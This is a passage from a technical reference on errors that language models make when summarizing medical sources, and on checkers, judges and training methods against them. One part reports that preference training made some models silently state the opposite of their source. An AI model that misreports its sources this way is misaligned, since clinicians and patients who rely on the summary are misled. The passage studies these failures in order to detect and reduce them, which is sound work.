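- Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts too. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product.
- *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covered 100 hospital stays of three to six days in San Francisco. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 22 attending physicians reviewed the summaries blind. They rated the average potential for harm at 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for physicians, on a scale from 0 to 7.
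- In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the model's notes scored 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety. Physicians' notes scored 4.90 and 4.50.

In practice, a doctor usually edits the model's draft. Stanford researchers deployed their own system in one hospital unit in August 2025 and emailed draft summaries to the unit's 11 physicians every morning, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the physicians used text from the drafts in 57% of 384 discharges and that missing details were the main concern. Doctors can remove wrong statements they recognize, but they are less likely to restore missing details because nothing in the draft shows where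 something was left out.

### Summaries of medical evidence

Summaries of research raise a different problem because their readers usually have no patient in front of them who could reveal a mistake. An early study, *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), is still useful for its list of error types. Medical experts judged summaries that GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT wrote from the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews. Each summary drew on a single abstract, though the abstract itself combined many trials.

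Besides fabrications, the experts found "certainty illusions", in which a summary overstated or understated the certainty of a review's findings. One review found moderate-certainty evidence that a procedure on narrowed brain arteries raised the short-term risk of stroke and death, but the summary presented the evidence as weak. The experts also found "omitted attributes", as when a summary left out the type of dementia a review had covered, so its conclusion seemed to apply to dementia in general. In the best of the three set-ups, fewer than 10% of summaries contained factual inconsistencies. ChatGPT did worse when it received the whole abstract instead of only the objectives and main results.

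This study also shows how comparing models with humans can mislead. The experts judged that 28% of the conclusions written by the reviews' own authors contained fabrications, but the experts had only the abstracts, while the authors had written from the full reviews. The full text supported at least one apparent fabrication, about how severe the patients' condition was. Similarly, a doctor writing a discharge summary may remember something that nobody entered in the record, and a strict checker would count it as an invention.

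*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the registry records of 200 clinical trials. Each model wrote separate summaries of each trial for clinicians, patients and insurers, 1,800 in total. A small entailment classifier scored all of them, but one person rated only 51, on six scales from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

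The lowest average rating was 1.55, for claims that went beyond the record. For that average, the share of the 51 summaries that received a 1 must be between 45% (if none received a 3) and about 73% (if none received a 2). A 1 meant that the summary contained a clearly unsupported claim, in the opinion of one rater. The accuracy of numerical results had the second lowest average, 2.29.

The classifier's scores barely correlated with these ratings of unsupported claims (−0.06). *Faithful by Design* argues that a plausible addition receives a normal score because it doesn't contradict the record. But by definition, a claim that a text neither supports nor contradicts should get a low entailment score. It is more likely that the classifier was weak, since it gave the average sentence only a 0.16 to 0.25 probability of being supported, depending on the model.

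This weakness also limits the benchmark result most relevant to merging. In a second round, the models received ten abstracts of published papers with each trial record and were told to use the abstracts only as background. The share of sentences that the classifier accepted as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points. Adding the abstracts therefore did no visible harm, but the classifier seems to miss unsupported claims such as a result taken from another trial.

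### An assistant for midwives in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested whether a model follows several correct passages when given them. The system answers clinical questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where internet access is unreliable, so it runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 87 guideline documents, passes the three best passages to a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, and returns an answer with citations. Language models graded the answers, and nobody has yet tested the system with midwives.

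Ren tested writing separately from search by supplying passages already graded as highly relevant to 2,989 questions. One model flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 then sorted them by type. The table shows the results with the prompt the system uses.

| Model | Contradicted a passage | Added an unsupported claim | Both types, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (deployed) | 44 | 55 | 3.3% |
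| Gemma 3n E4B | 88 | 105 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21 | 90 | 3.7% |

The contradictions include wrong doses and thresholds. Qwen, which is about a hundred times larger than the deployed model, contradicted its passages half as often but added more material of its own, so the two models' totals were similar.

The rates are probably too low, because the first model missed some errors. When GPT-5 also checked samples of the answers that had passed, the estimate for the deployed model rose to 23.1%. Ren distrusts that estimate because it counts sound medical detail as an error whenever the three passages don't contain it. By the same method, Qwen's rate with another prompt rose from 1.0% to 96.0%, mostly because its answers were long.

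In 16 cases, the passages disagreed with each other. One World Health Organization document defines active labor as starting at a cervical dilation of 4 cm, and another at 5 cm. An answer that gives only one of these numbers hides the disagreement, and a checker could mark either number wrong.

In another of the 16, the sources conflict only under one condition. A WHO training module calls a placenta retained if it has not come out within an hour of the birth. Guidance from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, sets the limit at 30 minutes if staff actively manage this stage and 60 minutes if they don't. The two agree for births without active management, but an answer that says only "one hour" would be wrong by NICE's standard for actively managed births.

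Ren also tested the whole system, with live search, on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. A model judge rated 11 of Gemma 3n's answers as dangerous, and a second model upheld about 10 of these ratings. One answer gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. The same judge flagged one of Gemma 4's answers, but the second model rated that answer correct. Clinicians have not confirmed these ratings. The paper doesn't report whether the retrieved passages contained the right dose, so the penicillin error may have come from search or from the model's memory.

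### Sorting the errors by type

Most of these studies used broad categories, so only some of their errors can be matched to the types in this reference.

| Type of error | Closest match | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Conflation | "Contextual" errors, which mix unrelated topics (Asgari and colleagues) | 33 of 191 hallucinations |
| Conflation | Interim plan given as the final one; former drinker described as a former smoker (Williams and colleagues) | 3 of 122 errors |
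| Dropped condition | "Omitted attributes" (Tang, Sun and colleagues) | Known from examples only |
| Raised certainty | "Certainty illusions", which also include lowered certainty (Tang, Sun and colleagues) | Known from examples only |
| Hidden disagreement | Answers based on conflicting passages (Ren) | Up to 16 |
| Omission | Relevant information missing (Williams and colleagues) | 64 of 122 errors |
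| Fabrication | Content with no basis in the transcript (Asgari and colleagues) | 82 of 191 hallucinations |
| Fabrication | Content with no basis in the note (Williams and colleagues) | 48 of 122 errors |

Fewer than half of the hallucinations in the mock consultations were fabrications. Of the rest, 56 were "negations", in which the note denied something the transcript established, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. A search for invented content would miss many errors of these two kinds, because the transcript does mention their subject.

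Conflations look rare in the table, but a single note gives a model few chances to make one. They were more common in a task where similar terms recurred. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of a procedure that removes clots from arteries in the brain. Hallucination rates were 23% to 25%, and about three quarters of the errors gave the wrong side of the body or the wrong vessel. Such an error could be a conflation if the report mentioned both sides; otherwise it was a misreading.

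The omission count probably includes some dropped conditions, since a reviewer would record a missing exception as missing information. None of these studies measured how often a summary widened a claim, which Peters and Chin-Yee measured, or how often it used evidence about the wrong drug, which *Deceptive Grounding* measured.

### Low averages and serious harm

In the study of emergency visits, an experienced emergency physician rated the potential harm of each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, but this is weak evidence that the summaries were safe, because one serious error barely changes an average over 122 mostly trivial ones. The worst error scored 6, and removing it would lower the average only to 0.53.

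In that case, the diagnosis had been redacted, and the model filled in vertigo that was probably due to a stroke. The patient actually had a migraine. A complete record would probably have prevented this error. The next two errors were ordinary omissions, and both scored 4 for potential permanent harm. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the emergency response for a suspected stroke, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye.

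Two such omissions in 100 summaries would mean about 20 a week in a hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a week, which is roughly how many the Dutch hospital discharges. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the data are compatible with anywhere from about 2 to 70 a week. The omissions would be in unedited drafts by an old model, and many would cause no harm because another doctor knew the facts. Still, a reader could not detect them from the average score of 0.57.

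An average over patients can hide harm in the same way. Suppose an answer about drug A omits the kidney exception, so readers with an eGFR below 30 receive double the correct dose. If they are 2% of readers, and the error scores 4 for them and 0 for everyone else, the average is 0.08, and the answer looks almost perfectly safe.

The Guardian reported on an AI Overview of normal liver test results that could be right for many readers but falsely reassure someone whose result was abnormal for their age, sex or ethnicity. Google replied that it works to make broad improvements when overviews lack context.

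## How to detect these errors

The clinicians in these studies found errors by comparing summaries with notes and transcripts. This takes too long for a system that writes thousands of answers a day. Automatic checks are faster, and most are versions of the claim-level check.

### The claim-level check as an algorithm

The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into n short claims.
2. For each claim, find the source passages most likely to bear on it.
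3. Estimate the probability that each passage entails the claim, and keep the highest.
4. Accept the claim if that probability is above a threshold, and report the share of claims accepted.

For a claim c, passages d₁, d₂, … and a threshold t, this means

support(c) = the largest of P(d₁ entails c), P(d₂ entails c), …

score = (number of claims with support(c) > t) / n

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a working system that checks whether at least one document supports each claim. Software cuts the documents into chunks of 15 sentences and selects the best five for each claim. A small entailment model accepts the claim if it puts the probability of support above 99%, and a model judge decides the remaining cases.

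Applied to the merged answer about drugs A and B, the check gives these results:

| Claim in the answer | Closest text in the leaflets | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A twice a day | Twice a day | Accept | Accept |
| Drug B twice a day | Once a day | Reject | Reject |
| Drug A at 500 mg | 500 mg, or 250 mg if eGFR is below 30 | Accept | Reject |
| Drug B at 100 mg | 50 mg, then 100 mg after two weeks if pain persists | Accept | Reject |
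| Drug B improves sleep | One small trial suggests it may ease sleep | Reject | Reject |
| **Score** | | **60%** | **20%** |

Both checkers catch the conflation and the raised certainty. Suppose the model then corrects those two errors:

> Take drug A at 500 mg twice a day and drug B at 100 mg once a day. Drug B may ease sleep.

The lenient checker now gives the answer 100%, although both doses still lack their conditions.

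The average can also hide an error that the check has found. An answer with 19 correct claims and one dangerous dose scores 95%. *CLATTER* (2025) uses a stricter rule, under which a text fails unless the source entails every part of it.

### Errors in the first steps

Splitting an answer into claims can remove a condition before the checker looks at any source. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) applied FActScore's splitting method to medical advice and labelled the 75 claims from three chatbot answers. Of these, 17 had lost a condition or another qualification. One sentence advised that if certain tests were uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist. The resulting claims included "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", with no link between them.

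A prompt written for medical advice reduced the number of incomplete claims to 4 of 39. Three answers are too few for a precise rate, but losing a condition matters because it can make a good answer and a bad one look the same. If splitting an answer into claims removes the kidney condition from a correct answer about drug A, the checker receives the same "500 mg" as it would from an answer that never mentioned kidneys.

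*DecMetrics* (2025) includes a test for this loss that rejoins the split claims and estimates whether they entail the original sentence. If they don't, the claims have left out some of the sentence's information.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide a conflation. If "Both drugs are taken twice a day" becomes "The drug is taken twice a day", leaflet A supports the claim and the error about drug B goes undetected.

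The third step has a different weakness, because some claims need two passages. No single leaflet shows that people take drug A more often than drug B. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) measured this problem with questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. An entailment model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.10 when it read one necessary paragraph and 0.56 when it read both. A necessary paragraph paired with an irrelevant one gave only 0.13, so the extra length explained little of the increase. Kumar was testing ways to filter passages before a model writes its answer, but checking a finished answer relies on the same kind of estimate.

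*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes software that tests each claim against the whole source, and also against every part when the source is divided into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. This takes at most 31 tests per claim.

### A field-by-field check

A check for synthesis errors should establish which drug a claim concerns, when it applies and how certain it is. One way to do this is to turn every statement in the sources and the answer into a record with separate fields. The table shows the records for the two leaflets (A1 to B4) and the original merged answer (R1 to R5).

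| Record | Entity | Attribute | Value | Unit | Condition | Population | Certainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Drug A | Dose | 500 | mg | eGFR 30 or above | Adults | Firm | Leaflet A |
| A2 | Drug A | Dose | 250 | mg | eGFR below 30 | Adults | Firm | Leaflet A |
| A3 | Drug A | Frequency | 2 | per day | None | Adults | Firm | Leaflet A |
| B1 | Drug B | Dose | 50 | mg | At the start | Adults | Firm | Leaflet B |
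| B2 | Drug B | Dose | 100 | mg | After two weeks, if pain persists | Adults | Firm | Leaflet B |
| B3 | Drug B | Frequency | 1 | per day | None | Adults | Firm | Leaflet B |
| B4 | Drug B | Effect on sleep | Better | – | None | Not given | Tentative | Leaflet B |
| R1 | Drug A | Frequency | 2 | per day | None | Not given | Firm | Answer |
| R2 | Drug B | Frequency | 2 | per day | None | Not given | Firm | Answer |
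| R3 | Drug A | Dose | 500 | mg | None | Not given | Firm | Answer |
| R4 | Drug B | Dose | 100 | mg | None | Not given | Firm | Answer |
| R5 | Drug B | Effect on sleep | Better | – | None | Not given | Firm | Answer |

The condition in A1 follows from the exception, since the 500 mg dose applies only to people the exception doesn't cover. The condition doesn't appear in the leaflet in those words.

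The software first checks each answer record against the source records with the same entity and attribute. If none has the same value, it looks for that value under other entities. Finding it there suggests a conflation, and not finding it anywhere suggests a fabrication or a misread number. If a source record does have the same value, the software compares the two records' condition, population and certainty.

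The second comparison runs from the sources to the answer. For each entity and attribute in the answer, the software looks for source records that are missing from the answer. It also looks for source records that differ from each other only in value, such as the two World Health Organization definitions of active labor, 4 cm and 5 cm, because these may be a disagreement that the answer should report.

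| Direction | Records | Difference | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to sources | R1 and A3 | None | None |
| Answer to sources | R2 and B3 | 2 instead of 1; A3 has the value 2 | Conflation |
| Answer to sources | R3 and A1 | Kidney condition missing | Dropped condition |
| Answer to sources | R4 and B2 | Waiting period and pain condition missing | Dropped condition |
| Answer to sources | R5 and B4 | Firm instead of tentative | Raised certainty |
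| Sources to answer | A2 | No dose for weak kidneys | Dropped condition |
| Sources to answer | B1 | No starting dose | Dropped condition |

The second direction is needed to catch missing doses, even though the first has already flagged both doses here. Suppose the answer had instead given 500 mg of drug A "if your eGFR is 30 or above". That record would match A1 in full, and only the second direction would show that the answer gave no dose for people with an eGFR below 30.

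The software also needs the user's question. All five answer records lack a population, while four of the source records they match are limited to adults. These differences don't matter if the question shows that the user is an adult. An eGFR of 90 in the question would also make both kidney flags unnecessary. Any other omission matters only if the missing record would make this user withdraw a conclusion.

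Matching records by drug also helps find exceptions that appear in another drug's leaflet. In the earlier example, leaflet B included an instruction for people who also take drug A to halve their dose of drug A. That instruction becomes a record about drug A, so the software compares it with the 500 mg dose. Caruzzo and colleagues' check for evidence about the wrong drug corresponds to comparing only the entity field.

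### Where extraction fails

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes what is probably the closest published method. A model turns each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, and adds qualifiers where necessary. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" gets one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments. The same model then marks which parts are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the statement loses one of its three points instead of failing completely.

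The resulting scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT differed from human scores by an average of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither of two rival methods came this close with any of the five models tested. The researchers also checked the extraction step on long answers about subjects such as virology and business. According to two model judges, 1.5% to 2% of the extracted facts did not follow from the original text, and about 5% contained an unclear reference.

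These rates are low for a single fact, but errors accumulate. If each record has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a set of 50 records has a 64% chance of containing at least one error.

Several of these errors could affect the leaflets:

- "Both drugs" has to produce two records. A single record for an entity called "both drugs" would match nothing.
- A condition may appear only in a heading. This kind of lost context caused most of the extraction errors that Xie and Du found in clinical guidelines.
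- "Every 12 hours" and "twice a day" have to become the same value.
- A model that attached drug A's frequency to drug B in the answer might do the same when it reads the leaflets. The two wrong records would then agree, and the error would go unnoticed.

Using a different model for extraction would make the last problem less likely. Storing the exact source words with each record would let a person check the record against them.

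For short claims with the evidence supplied, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger got better results by asking a model to judge the claim directly than by checking it field by field. With one version of Qwen3.5, the direct check had an F1 score of 87.6 out of 100, compared with 83.5 for their field-by-field method. With a larger version, the gap was only 0.3 points. Their method was sometimes too strict because it rejected a claim if any one detail failed. Field-by-field checking makes more sense for long answers that merge several sources, where a reviewer needs to know which detail is wrong.

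### Model judges and several documents

A model judge can read all the sources together, but it is less accurate when they conflict. Wan and colleagues tested checkers on eight sets of human-labelled summaries. On the hardest set, summaries of news articles that disagreed, the best method had a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. On summaries of ordinary groups of news articles, the best result was 64.5%.

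Because document order affected the judge's accuracy, Wan and colleagues recommend scoring a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. This makes order irrelevant, and it lowered their GPT-4o judge's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. But no test then covers two documents at once, which is the weakness Kumar measured.

When a judge compares two summaries, its verdict can also depend on their order. *Multi2* (2025) reports that judges of multi-document summaries remained extremely sensitive to position. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the unstable verdicts, though it doubles the number of judgments.

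The judges in those tests date from 2024 and early 2025. For a newer comparison, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, used 2,675 answers that annotators had compared with their source material. They tested the language model gpt-6-sol and several decision models, which return a verdict and a probability instead of text. Three judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, but made different mistakes:

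| Judge | Faulty answers missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% |

These judges have similar accuracy, but they are not interchangeable. Their confidence doesn't reliably identify their mistakes either. Across all five kinds of error in the study, gpt-6-sol made 69% of its mistakes while reporting at least 90% confidence.

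Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what counts as support. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 judged whether medical evidence supported 300 claims. They agreed on 91.3%, and most disagreements involved a short inference. For example, the evidence advised against a drug if the patient's eGFR was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. GPT-5.5's stricter standard is defensible in this example, because the drug might need a lower dose at some eGFR above 30.

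A model used as a judge can also rate answers too highly. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) had a model rate how closely medical answers followed their retrieved passages. In 33.9% of responses, the rating was high even though a separate program had not found the correct answer in the passages. That program looked for similar words and meanings, so it may have missed some passages that contained the answer.

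Even the human labels that researchers use to rank judges can be too lenient. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four benchmarks in which annotators gave each summary a single label. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but on two of the benchmarks the labels consistently followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than the quality of the worst sentence. The other two gave mixed results.

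The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which five models had all rejected the same sentence. A manual review found that 61 of 78 such sentences were unfaithful. A judge that overlooks a single bad sentence can therefore rank above a stricter one, because the annotators overlooked it too.

### Tracing sentences through attention

Another approach uses the attention weights that a model computes while writing. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinTrace, a tool that uses these weights to link each sentence of a clinical summary to its source.

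For each token t of the summary, ClinTrace averages the attention to every source token i over all the model's layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer). Call this average aₜ(i). The tool then adds up the attention to each source sentence S and keeps the largest total:

cₜ = the largest value, over all source sentences S, of Σ aₜ(i) for i in S

The source sentence with the largest total becomes the token's source. A summary sentence cites every source sentence that is the source of enough of its tokens. The summary sentence's groundedness score combines the values of cₜ, for example by averaging them. A low score means the model's attention was spread thinly, so the sentence may have no clear basis.

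The citations mostly agreed with those chosen by a separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, with F1 scores between 88 and 97 out of 100. The groundedness scores were less reliable. Yan and colleagues measured how often an unfaithful sentence scored lower than a faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medically trained model, but only 0.59 for the general model Qwen3-8B. A simple comparison of sentence meanings did about as well for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (0.76) and better for Qwen3-8B (0.70).

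Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. For every 100 sentences, about 16 of the 20 withheld were unfaithful, but about 22 of the 38 unfaithful sentences remained. Claude Opus 4.6 also labeled these sentences, and those with only partial support counted as unfaithful.

A conflation could get a high groundedness score. When the model writes that drug B is taken twice a day, its attention may be concentrated on the dosing line in leaflet A. The score measures that concentration, not whether the attention is on the right drug. The citation could be more useful, because a sentence about drug B that cites leaflet A might be a conflation. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, since each of their summaries was based on a single report or conversation. High attention to a passage also doesn't prove that the passage determined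 the wording.

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) describes a test for unsupported sentences that removes the source text and measures how much less probable each sentence becomes. Removing one passage at a time shows which passage affected a sentence's probability most. A model judge rated that passage as at least partly supporting the sentence in 88.1% of cases, compared with 16.4% for a random passage. The method improved four weaker checkers but not the two strongest.

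### Finding what is missing

None of these tools detects a missing exception, because they all start from sentences in the answer. Omission detectors start from the source instead, and their main difficulty is deciding which of its many details belong in a summary.

*OmitEHR* (2026) predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary, based on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It then lists the important sentences that a language model's summary doesn't cover. Two physicians reviewed the results for 25 hospital stays without knowing which method had produced them. OmitEHR found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary that at least one physician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a method based entirely on language models. Running OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary.

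Past summaries are a sensible guide to what clinicians usually need but may be a weaker guide to exceptions. A detail that matters to 2% of patients will rarely appear in them, so a detector trained on them could rate it as unimportant. The field-by-field check doesn't depend on past summaries. It looks for every source record about a drug and attribute that the answer mentions, so it will also raise more false alarms.

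*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper detector for French medical texts. The detector uses a small model to represent the words of the source and the summary as vectors, then looks for unusual differences between them. The paper describes the detector's performance as satisfactory compared with GPT-based methods.

### Asking about certainty

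An LLM judge asked only "Is this summary faithful?" might not notice a missing "may". The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* has the judge score a summary on 30 specific questions. Six are about certainty, and one is about missing conditions and exceptions that change the meaning. A small neural network, trained on English examples with human labels, turns the scores into a verdict.

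With a large Qwen3 model as the judge, this method had an average balanced accuracy of 74.9% on news summaries in eight languages, compared with 70.1% when the judge gave a verdict directly. When the judge combined its own scores, the accuracy was 74.3%, so most of the gain came from the questions. The study doesn't report a separate result for the certainty questions, so the other questions may account for the improvement.

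For a record's certainty field, comparing the two texts directly, as Belem and colleagues did, is probably better than labeling each one separately.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in about 6% of the sentences that leading models such as GPT-5 wrote in summaries. If a similar share of claims, say 50 in 1,000, were distorted, a checker that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest would flag 45 distorted claims and 38 accurate ones.

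| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 83 flags are right, or 54%. If p is the share of claims that are distorted, s the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of correct claims that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

The share of a checker's flags that are correct falls as the writing model improves, because fewer claims are distorted. If only 1% of claims were distorted, 19% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

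The error rates that Liu, Xue and colleagues measured give a sense of what current judges might do with the same 1,000 claims:

| Judge | Distorted claims caught (of 50) | Correct claims flagged (of 950) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 47 | 274 | 15% |
| jev | 40 | 137 | 22% |
| pplx | 34 | 30 | 53% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers measured the rates on whole answers, not single claims. They still show that the best judge depends on how many flags people can review. A hospital with enough reviewers might prefer gpt-6-sol, which would miss only three errors, while a service with few reviewers might choose pplx and accept 16 missed errors.

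The checker in the first example would save human reviewers a lot of time. At two minutes per claim, checking the 83 flagged claims takes less than three hours, while checking all 1,000 takes more than 33. Showing the two records side by side with the differing field marked would make the review faster still.

The same checker would be a poor basis for rejecting answers automatically. If its false alarms are independent, a system that rejects any answer with a flagged claim would reject 56% of answers containing 20 claims, all of them correct. Deleting only the flagged claims could be worse. It would remove 38 correct claims, and if one of them were the kidney exception for drug A, the deletion would introduce a dropped-condition error.

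Reviewers may assume that the five distorted claims the checker didn't flag are correct. Random checks would find few of them, since only about one in 183 unflagged claims is wrong. Reviewers could instead read every claim about a dose or a contraindication, flagged or not, and rely on the flags for the rest.

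## How to train and design models against these errors

A checker finds errors only after a model has written them. Developers could prevent some by changing how they train the model or how a system assembles its answers. But training can also make a model less faithful to its sources, depending on the examples and rewards.

### Errors that training may teach

After a model has learned from large amounts of general text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example answers, such as summaries that people wrote. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

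The clearest evidence of harm comes from training on example answers. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turn accounts of hospital stays into discharge instructions for patients. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in its test summaries before supervised fine-tuning on clinician-written instructions and 57 after. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8, while the text became more fluent.

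The clinicians who wrote the examples probably knew things about their patients that the accounts omitted. A model trained on such examples learns to add details that its sources don't contain. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on summaries that a checker had selected for accuracy, its error rate hardly changed, from 10.7% before to 10.1% after (*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*).

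Training a model on example answers can teach it to fabricate. Examples that overstate a finding or omit a condition might also teach it those errors, but this is conjecture.

Models write some training text, and they can make merging errors in it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) split texts into claims, removed the unsupported ones and had Llama 3 8B merge the rest into new training texts. With perfect merging, every claim in the new texts would have been supported. In a test on biographies, 94.4% were supported when Mistral-7B had written the original texts, and 92.7% when Llama 2 had.

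The researchers examined 20 of the texts with errors and attributed the errors in 5 of them to merging. They call such errors relatively rare. If merging caused a quarter of the unsupported claims, it affected less than 2% of all claims. Each text was about one person, so there were few chances for conflation. When the researchers tried Mistral-7B and Llama 2 as the merging model, both also tended to leave claims out.

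People who rate answers might also prefer short, confident and broad ones, and so teach models to drop conditions and hedges. In Mehri and colleagues' study of discharge summaries, points for brevity offset points lost for omissions, which shows how a rating can favor an incomplete answer. But no one seems to have directly tested whether such preferences cause trained models to drop conditions or sound more certain than their sources.

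### When a model disagrees with its source

Preference training has a measurable effect on a related problem. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their main claim. Models tended to agree with the claim in one version and disagree with it in the other. The researchers had 22 models summarize both versions and calculated

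faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries of agreeable claims − share of faithful summaries of disagreeable claims

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model separately noted that it disagreed. The researchers compared the gap after SFT with the gap after direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training.

| Model | Gap after SFT (points) | Gap after DPO (points) | Ratio |
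|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 7.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 2.3 |

The ratios exaggerate the role of DPO, because DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which already has a gap. In a model trained for the study, SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1. DPO also made the errors harder to notice. On safety topics, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that stated the opposite of the source without any warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

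The claims that models disagreed with were often false, including health misinformation and wrong answers to mathematical problems. A model has some reason not to repeat such claims, though it should say that it disagrees. The study therefore shows that training after the first stage can make models less faithful to their sources, but not that it causes errors when the sources are correct. On subjective topics, where models had no firm belief, the gap was close to zero. A correct source, such as a new guideline that reverses older advice, might trigger the same behavior if it contradicts what a model has learned, but the study did not test this.

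The choice of preference pairs seems to matter. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs so that the preferred answer was the faithful summary of a disagreeable source, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

### Pairs that differ by one error

Preference training can target synthesis errors if the rejected answer is a copy of the faithful one with a single error. For the leaflets on drugs A and B, the pairs could look like this:

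| Answer | Text | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Take drug A at 500 mg twice a day, unless your eGFR is below 30, in which case take 250 mg twice a day. Start drug B at 50 mg once a day. | None |
| Rejected, first pair | Take drug A at 50 mg twice a day, unless your eGFR is below 30, in which case take 250 mg twice a day. Start drug B at 500 mg once a day. | Conflation (doses swapped) |
| Rejected, second pair | Take drug A at 500 mg twice a day. Start drug B at 50 mg once a day. | Dropped condition |

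For each pair, DPO reduces the loss

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, here the question and both leaflets.
- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer.
- π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in these probabilities.
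- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens before the first difference between the two answers cancel out of the bracket. Near-identical pairs therefore focus training on the dose or the exception instead of on style.

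If the rejected answer in every preference pair omits an exception found in the sources, the model may learn to write longer answers or to add exceptions everywhere. The training set should therefore also include pairs in which the sources contain no exception and the rejected answer invents one.

### What preference training has achieved

In the closest published test, swapping facts alone did not improve faithfulness. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) created rejected answers by replacing names and other entities in correct summaries with false values. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, then scored 0.71 for faithfulness, compared with 0.73 after SFT alone. Also adding a little unsupported material to the rejected answers raised the score to 0.77, but adding more removed the gain. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to recognize differences in style if the preferred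 and rejected answers differ too much.

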